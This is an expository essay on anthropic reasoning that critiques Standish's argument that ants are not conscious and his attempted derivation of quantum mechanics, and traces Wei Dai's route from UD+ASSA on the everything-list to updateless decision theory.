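If birth is a random draw, one can ask why we were not born as ants, which far outnumber humans. Standish answers, in the book and a later paper, that ants are probably not conscious. The argument requires a probability of being one kind of observer rather than another, which Standish gets by counting the animals on Earth. This probability does not follow from the observer moments, because a newborn who knows nothing is compatible with every description, so its observer moment is the whole ensemble, whatever its species.

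He relies on Damuth's law, under which a species' population density is proportional to its body mass m to the power −3/4. Small species therefore tend to have more members, and there are also more small species. As an illustration, if each tenfold range of mass contained equally many species, the number of animals per unit of mass would be proportional to m^-1.75, and the number in a whole tenfold range to m^-0.75. A range 10^7 times heavier, roughly the difference between a 5-milligram insect and a 50-kilogram human, would then have 10^-5.25 times as many animals, or about one for every 180,000 in the lighter range.

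*Ants are not Conscious* (Standish, 2008) uses a different density. A field study of grassland insects found that the number of species of a given mass varies as the square root of the number of individuals. Combined with Damuth's law, this gives m^-1.5, and the same step of 10^7 then reduces the number by a factor of about 3,200. The exponents differ greatly, but both put most animals at the light end. Standish admits that the study covered only insects and left out the hugely diverse nematode worms, so applying its result to mammals is a long extrapolation.

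He then calculates how likely an observer is to weigh more than 10 kg if every animal above some minimum mass is conscious:

| Smallest conscious animal | Chance of weighing over 10 kg | Standish's confidence that the hypothesis is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 0.00001 | 99.7% |
| Ant | 0.0001 | 99% |
| Pygmy shrew | 0.014 | about 90% |

He does not regard the last figure as significant, so the argument cannot rule out that all mammals are conscious.

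The last column rests on a faulty calculation. Standish sets the prior probability that all animals are conscious to 1 "for the sake of argument", but no evidence can lower a probability of 1. The argument still works when this is corrected. If only animals above 1 kg are conscious, the same density gives a 0.32 chance of weighing over 10 kg, about 32,000 times the chance if nematodes are included. Someone who is choosing between these two hypotheses and starts out 99% sure that all animals are conscious should be only 0.3% sure after considering that they themselves weigh over 10 kg.

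### The check against national populations

Standish was born in Australia, which has about a fiftieth of China's population, so the same reasoning might seem to imply, absurdly, that Chinese people are not conscious. His first answer is that about 80% of people are not Chinese, so it is unsurprising not to be Chinese. In the book he added that the number of countries with population x falls roughly as 1/x, so the greater number of small countries offsets their smaller populations.

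The 2008 paper corrects this and uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the population follows a bell curve. It fits the data about 10^11 times as well as the 1/x law. Standish concludes that a person is more likely to be in a middle-ranked country such as Kuwait or Estonia than in India or China, but he confuses the typical country with the one where a typical person lives. By the paper's own figures, India and China together have about 2.4 billion people, far more than all the countries the size of Kuwait combined.

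The check still works for a simpler reason. About 2.1 billion people, or about a third of humanity, live in countries with populations between 10 and 100 million, like Australia, so being born in Australia is unremarkable. By contrast, if nematodes were conscious, weighing over 10 kg would be a 1 in 100,000 event.

### Whom to count, and how much

The conclusion depends heavily on the reference class, the set of observers from which we imagine ourselves drawn. Standish uses all conscious animals on Earth. If the class instead includes only observers who can understand anthropic arguments, it excludes ants whether or not they are conscious, so our body mass is no evidence either way. He acknowledges that one can read the paper as a claim about who belongs in the reference class rather than about consciousness itself.

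The argument depends just as much on weighting all animals equally. In the m^-1.75 example, giving each animal a weight proportional to m^0.75 makes every tenfold range of mass equally probable, which removes the case against conscious ants. This weighting is not especially contrived, since an animal's metabolic rate rises with mass in roughly the same way. Standish says that the measure is "already known empirically", but a census gives only the number of animals, not the weight each should have. His own theory gives observer moments a measure according to their complexity, which a count of animals ignores.

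Even counting observers is difficult when they can be copied. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, imagine a thousand simulated people in ten groups of a hundred. The members of each group are identical, and each group bets on a different horse in a ten-horse race. If identical simulations count as one observer, each has a 1/10 chance of winning. But if tiny changes then made the simulations in the winning group differ from each other, there would be a hundred winners among 109 observers, and the chance of having won would rise to 100/109. Schneider and Olum therefore count duplicates separately, but they find no clear way to exclude stored data or even abstract sequences of numbers from the reference class, the set of observers being counted. Standish's theory starts from such sequences. His measure avoids counting copies because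 each sequence exists only once, but it does not determine how to weight an ant relative to a human.

The Doomsday argument applies the same kind of sampling to the order of human births. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far and that each of us is a random draw from all humans who will ever live. Then there is a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5%, in which case fewer than 2 trillion people will ever be born. At 135 million births a year, humanity would then have at most about 14,000 years left.

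Both arguments fail under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, by which one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. The extra weight for larger populations exactly cancels the lower probability of being an unusual member of them, because the number of unusual members is the same under either hypothesis. There are equally many animals over 10 kg whether or not nematodes are conscious, and equally many people born before today whether humanity's future is short or long. Standish's conclusion about ants therefore depends on which sampling rule is correct, and the ensemble of descriptions does not determine that.

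### Quantum mechanics as a theory of observation

Standish's most ambitious claim about experience is that quantum mechanics follows from how observers select actual outcomes from possible ones. He writes ψ for the ensemble of experiences possible at a given time. Under his projection postulate, an observer exists for each possible outcome, so each finds their own outcome random. An observation divides ψ into parts, one for each outcome, whose probabilities add up to 1. He then allows sums of these parts with numerical coefficients, which he interprets as measures over observers who choose different measurements. He takes the coefficients to be complex numbers because, he argues, the most general measures are complex. He uses the probabilities to define lengths and angles, so that the states form a Hilbert space, the mathematical setting of quantum mechanics. Finally, he assumes that each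 part evolves by the same law as the whole, which he takes to make the law linear. Keeping the total probability at 1 then gives the general form of Schrödinger's equation.

The complex coefficients are the most doubtful step. Half of a group of observers can choose a measurement, but it is hard to see what a negative or imaginary fraction of them would mean. Standish explains negative measures with two states of an electron's spin that look the same when measured along one axis and opposite along another, but this example comes from quantum mechanics, the theory he is trying to derive. Complex measures are also not the most general kind, since measures can have vectors as values. Linear evolution is a further assumption, and it would not be enough to give quantum mechanics, because ordinary probabilities also evolve linearly. Quantum mechanics differs because contributions to an outcome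 can cancel, which depends on the coefficients he assumed. The derivation recovers the rule that probabilities are squared lengths, but Standish had already used those probabilities to define length. He also does not derive the correspondence principle, which tells physicists how to represent position and momentum. Without it, the theory cannot predict the energy levels of a hydrogen atom.

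## How is the principle connected with Wei Dai's decision theory?

Standish's theory is about what an observer should expect to see. Wei Dai started from a similar question on the everything-list and ended with a theory of what an observer should do, which he called updateless decision theory (UDT). Standish posted on the same list, and both men assumed that all possible worlds exist. The messages show that Dai's question influenced Standish's proposal, but they don't show any influence in the other direction.

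### The debate about measure

When Dai opened the list in January 1998, he suggested several questions for discussion, including what probability distribution to use for "the universe that I am in" and whether, before observing anything, we should expect infinitely many observers. The first question is hard to avoid for anyone who believes that every possible universe exists, because any observation fits some universe, and only a measure can make some observations more likely than others.

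The members never agreed on a measure. In March 2001, Jesse Mazer (2001), in *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, asked for ideas about a measure on everything. Michiel de Jong counted four options in Mazer's message: there is no global measure, each distinct structure gets one vote, only one measure is consistent with some more basic assumptions, or one works backwards from the computations inside a universe. De Jong added a fifth option, using the universal distribution as if it were the true measure, because it approximates any candidate to within a constant factor. For example, if a 20-bit program can compute the candidate, the universal distribution gives every outcome at least about a millionth of the candidate's probability, and enough evidence will make up for that factor. This guarantee covers only measures that a program can compute.

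### UD+ASSA

Dai had made his own proposal two years earlier. On 14 January 1999, he argued in *consciousness based on information or computation?* (Dai, 1999) that two computers running identical AI programs on the same inputs should contribute twice as much to the measure of conscious experience as one. He then asked what a second computer would contribute if it only copied the first one's state after every step. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai posted the first description of what became UD+ASSA on 21 January.

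The proposal treats an observer moment as a string of bits, such as a complete scan of a brain at one instant. The string's measure is the probability that a universal computer fed with random bits will print it. Under the ASSA, this measure is the probability of being that observer moment. A short program for printing the string would probably simulate a whole universe and then locate the brain inside it.

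Hal Finney explained the advantage of this on 30 January, anticipating Hutter's point about the string of whole numbers. A program that only counts contributes almost nothing to a mind's measure, because the mind is so hard to locate in the output. The same is true of a vat of water in which some subset of the molecular collisions matches the firing of Finney's neurons. Finney's reservation was that a mind cannot know whether noise surrounds it, so it ought to be equally conscious either way.

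Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* adds that the method can handle infinite universes. Infinitely many copies of a person can't have equal shares of a finite probability, but they can have shares that shrink as the copies become harder to locate. The drawback is that two people whose experiences feel equally real can differ greatly in measure. A person who takes ten more bits to locate than another has 1/1,024 of the other's measure.

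In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, Rolf Nelson (2007) relayed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later started the forum LessWrong. A believer in UD+ASSA might spend money on building a unique arrow pointing at themselves, so that a search program could find them more easily. Dai had given up UD+ASSA by then, but he didn't find the objection devastating, because the arrow might raise a person's measure very little and the money might do more good elsewhere.

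In July 1999, about six months after Dai's proposal, Standish took up Dai's question in a message that offered the uniform measure on infinite strings as "the universal measure sought by Wei Dai". The two measures would assign the same weights if the observer map O were a universal prefix machine. The message shows that Dai's question prompted Standish's proposal, but it doesn't show that Dai used the answer.

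### From probabilities to choices

Dai doubted self-sampling from the start. On 28 January 1999, he wrote that the premise of being a random selection cannot support new conclusions, because knowing who you actually are supersedes it. Two years later, in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) proposed doing without self-sampling. He imagined an unconscious oracle that answers people's questions to promote some goal. The oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that is considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all those instances gave it, and then it gives the best one. Dai argued that a person could decide in the same way, without asking how likely it is that a coin landed heads and without choosing a reference class.

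Jacques Mallah replied that one still needs to know whether the thought "I saw heads" has more measure than "I saw tails". That is right if one cares about the measure of thoughts. Dai answered that a goal can concern any property of the whole structure of computation, and that nothing constrains anthropic reasoning apart from a decision theory.

By March 2006 Dai had a general procedure, which he later called "a 2006 proto-UDT". He set it out in the message *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* (Dai, 2006), which treats the decision maker as a piece of mathematics. The decision maker identifies the structure that corresponds to its present observer moment, finds the larger structures that contain it, and decides which of those it cares about. It then deduces what each option would lead to in each structure and takes the option whose consequences it prefers overall. Dai saw no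 need to settle which structures exist physically, since the decision maker could not tell and might care about the others anyway. On this view, why anything exists makes no difference to what one should do.

Brent Meeker objected that the decision maker seems to be both a structure and something outside it. Dai replied that a structure can work out its own decisions only by making them. If there were a method for predicting them, one could build a machine that applied the method to itself and did the opposite of what was predicted.

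### The die

Dai publicly turned against UD+ASSA in September 2007. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, a mad scientist has destroyed your brain while scanning it and now runs you as a simulation, with no hope of escape. He throws a fair ten-sided die marked 0 to 9 and asks whether it shows 0. If you answer correctly, he will support your family. But if the die shows 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

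Suppose each of the ten outcomes happens in its own world, and all ten worlds have equal weight. Together the worlds contain 100 copies of you, and 91 of them are in the world where the die shows 0. The ASSA therefore gives that outcome a probability of 0.91.

| Your answer | Worlds where your family gets support | Copies of you in those worlds |
|---|---|---|
| "0" | 1 of 10 | 91 of 100 |
| "Not 0" | 9 of 10 | 9 of 100 |

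Dai would answer "not 0", because the number of copies makes no difference to the family. Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that this holds only if the family is not duplicated too. If the prize were a pleasant day for each copy, "0" would benefit 91 copies and "not 0" only nine. Dai can accept this, since he proposes comparing the outcomes one cares about.

Finney thought the case did not refute the ASSA. He argued that if the 91 copies lived on for days and became different people, the thought that you were probably one of them would be compelling, but you would still answer "not 0" for your family's sake. Dai replied that there is no reason to bother with the probability if we end up ignoring it.

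One can use the probability of 0.91 and still get Dai's answer. The 91 copies jointly produce a single payment, so each can count itself responsible for 1/91 of it. Answering "0" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01, and answering "not 0" is worth 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. The ratio is nine to one, as Dai says it should be. The example therefore refutes the rule of betting on whatever is more probable for you, but not the probability itself. The number of copies cancels out of the calculation, which supports Dai's claim that one could have left the copies out from the beginning.

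### Do the copies count?

Another objection is that the example tests the ASSA by simply counting copies, which may not match the universal distribution. Dai later reposted his messages on LessWrong as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, where a commenter noted that it takes extra bits to specify which copy you are. Singling out one of 91 takes about 6.5 bits, which divides each copy's measure by 91. The 91 copies together then have the same measure as the one copy in each of the other worlds, and the probability of 0 returns to 0.1. Rice's page describes the same effect in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a subject wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. If all three wakings are equally easy to specify, the probability of heads is 1/3, but if telling the two tails wakings apart takes an extra bit, it is 1/2.

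The right figure for the die depends on how the shortest programs locate you. If a program can specify "the only mind in the computer" when there is just one, then picking out one of 91 copies takes extra bits, which cancels the effect of having more copies. But if the program has to give a 20-bit memory address in every case, each copy has its own address and needs no extra bits, so the 91 copies together have 91 times the measure of one. UD+ASSA could thus give 0.1, 0.91 or something in between, depending on details of the computer.

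Dai's point still holds, but the example has to change. Instead of copying you, the scientist could multiply your measure by 91 in some other way, perhaps by using a very conspicuous arrow. Your family would still do better if you answered "not 0". If the right answer is obvious but the probability depends on memory addresses, it is hard to believe that the answer depends on the probability.

### Against a single objective measure

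The second part of Dai's case concerns the universal distribution itself. There are infinitely many universal computers, each with its own version of the distribution, and Dai could not imagine what would justify choosing one as the objective measure. Schmidhuber replied to a similar objection that any two machines differ by at most a constant. This is a good answer for someone predicting a long sequence, because the constant matters less as evidence accumulates, but it is less helpful to someone choosing which worlds to benefit. If the program that translates between two machines is 20 bits long, the weights they give a world can differ by a factor of about a million, and the person may get no further evidence before choosing.

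Dai's second argument was that computation is only a small part of mathematics. He already knew about oracle machines, imaginary computers that answer questions no program can, but he didn't realise how much lies beyond computation until he read Hartley Rogers's textbook on recursive functions. If we can't be sure that uncomputable worlds don't exist, we need a measure that gives them some weight. He also worried that an AI programmed with UD+ASSA would never accept evidence of anything uncomputable. He tried a measure based on the length of a structure's description in set theory, but wasn't sure which set theory to use. Such a measure would also leave out some conceivable things, such as a device that decides the truth of every statement about sets.

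Standish's ensemble only partly answers this argument, because it includes uncomputable strings but not all of mathematics. In 1999, Standish had expressed a similar doubt about restricting the ensemble to programs, but Dai attributes his own change of view to Rogers.

Dai then concluded that he no longer needed an objective measure. Its purpose had been to give the ASSA something to sample from, and he had rejected the ASSA. The remaining measures, those of the outcomes that a decision affects, could simply express how much one cares about those outcomes.

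### Two kinds of relativity

Dai applied this to the white rabbit problem in the October 2007 thread that Nelson started. Nelson described a universe that obeys our laws of physics until 1 November 2007 and different laws after that, and asked why we should not expect to be in it. Dai answered that he considers himself to be in both that universe and the lawful one. He cares little about such arbitrary worlds, so he acts as if only the lawful one existed. He defended this by citing their high algorithmic complexity.

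Nelson asked whether caring in this sense was just another name for probability. Dai said that it almost was, but that it allows preferences that probability rules out. For example, someone might rank eating an apple in universe A and an orange in universe B first, the reverse second, apples in both third, and oranges in both last. With an apple in A, this person prefers an orange in B, but with an orange in A, they prefer an apple in B. No probabilities and utilities fit this ranking, because if the total value is a weighted sum of a value for A and a value for B, what happens in A can't change which fruit is better in B. Dai saw nothing irrational in the preference if both universes exist. For people whose preferences can be written as a weighted sum, he interpreted the weights as their probabilities.

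Dai also rejected the idea that one should simply maximise one's own measure, because a selfish maximiser would be indifferent to the following bet. A fair coin toss decides whether you die instantly or have your measure doubled by running a synchronised copy of your brain. Your expected measure is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1, the same as if you refuse.

Standish also makes measure relative to the observer, but through the observer map O. In a message to the same thread, he gave an observer moment the measure 2^-C, where C is the number of bits the observer knows about the universe at that point. A different O would change what someone expects, whereas in Dai's theory different concerns would change what they choose, and there is no further fact about which world they should expect to find themselves in.

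This answers Dai's own 2001 objection, that Standish could not explain why we process information as we do, because Dai no longer claims to explain it. But he also gives up much of what Standish wanted from the ensemble. When asked why we live in a lawful universe, Dai could only answer tentatively that somebody has to live in the lawful ones, so it might as well be us. In his theory, Occam's razor becomes a description of what we care about, and a person who cared mainly about worlds full of flying rabbits would not be making a mistake. Dai therefore accepted a kind of moral relativism, though he said he would probably abandon it if someone showed him an objective procedure that made sense.

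### UDT and the question of influence

Dai published the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong in August 2009. The decision maker is a program S, whose input is all its memories and sensations. S models possible worlds as programs that call S, and it chooses the output with the best consequences across all of them, without first discarding the worlds that conflict with its input. In the die example, S receives the same input in all ten worlds, and "not 0" gives the best result overall.

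Skipping the update matters more in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the program starts with $100. A program disposed to pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one disposed to refuse ends with $100 either way. A program that first updates on seeing heads compares $0 with $100 and refuses, but UDT pays.

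The theory needs a way to weigh worlds against each other, and Dai supplied one in 2007. If preferences about different worlds are independent, a probability distribution and a utility function can represent them. Otherwise, a single utility function covers the histories of all the worlds together. He suggested Tegmark's ensemble of all mathematical structures as the default setting. He left open how to reason about uncertain mathematics and how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs.

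The line from the everything-list to UDT is therefore well documented, but Standish has no documented part in it. The 2009 post credits ideas discussed on LessWrong and some of Dai's own. Neither that post nor the 2001 proposal, the 2006 procedure or the two posts against UD+ASSA mentions Standish by name. Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a message by Dai on "probability and decision theory" from March 1998, sixteen months before Standish offered his measure. Dai did acknowledge another list member, Finney, saying that his 2002 message came close to some of the ideas behind Yudkowsky's related timeless decision theory. Arguing with Standish may have helped Dai see the problem with relative measures, but this is a guess.

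Dai has kept returning to these questions. His November 2025 post *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* links to both the 2009 post and the reposted case against UD+ASSA.

### The advice in Standish's book

*Theory of Nothing* (2006) assumes personal survival in its advice on pensions, euthanasia and altruism. If you will always experience some branch in which you are alive, you should plan for that experience. Dai's approach gives very different advice on saving for retirement. Suppose you survive to 110 in one branch out of a thousand. If personal survival holds, you are certain to experience being 110, so it is very important to have an income that never runs out. On Dai's approach, you weigh your comfort in that one branch against what the same money could do for your family in the other 999. Unless you care about the rare branch far more than the rest, you will save roughly what ordinary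 prudence recommends.

The two approaches also differ on euthanasia. For someone who is sure to survive from their own point of view, a lethal drug can only lead to experiences in which it failed, perhaps with injuries. Dai's method weighs those branches by how much the person cares about them, alongside the branches where the suffering ends and the effects on relatives in all of them. A forecast of your own experience also gives you no direct reason for altruism toward anyone whose fate you will never learn. Yet the prisoner in the die example has a reason to answer "not 0", even though he never finds out what happens to his family.
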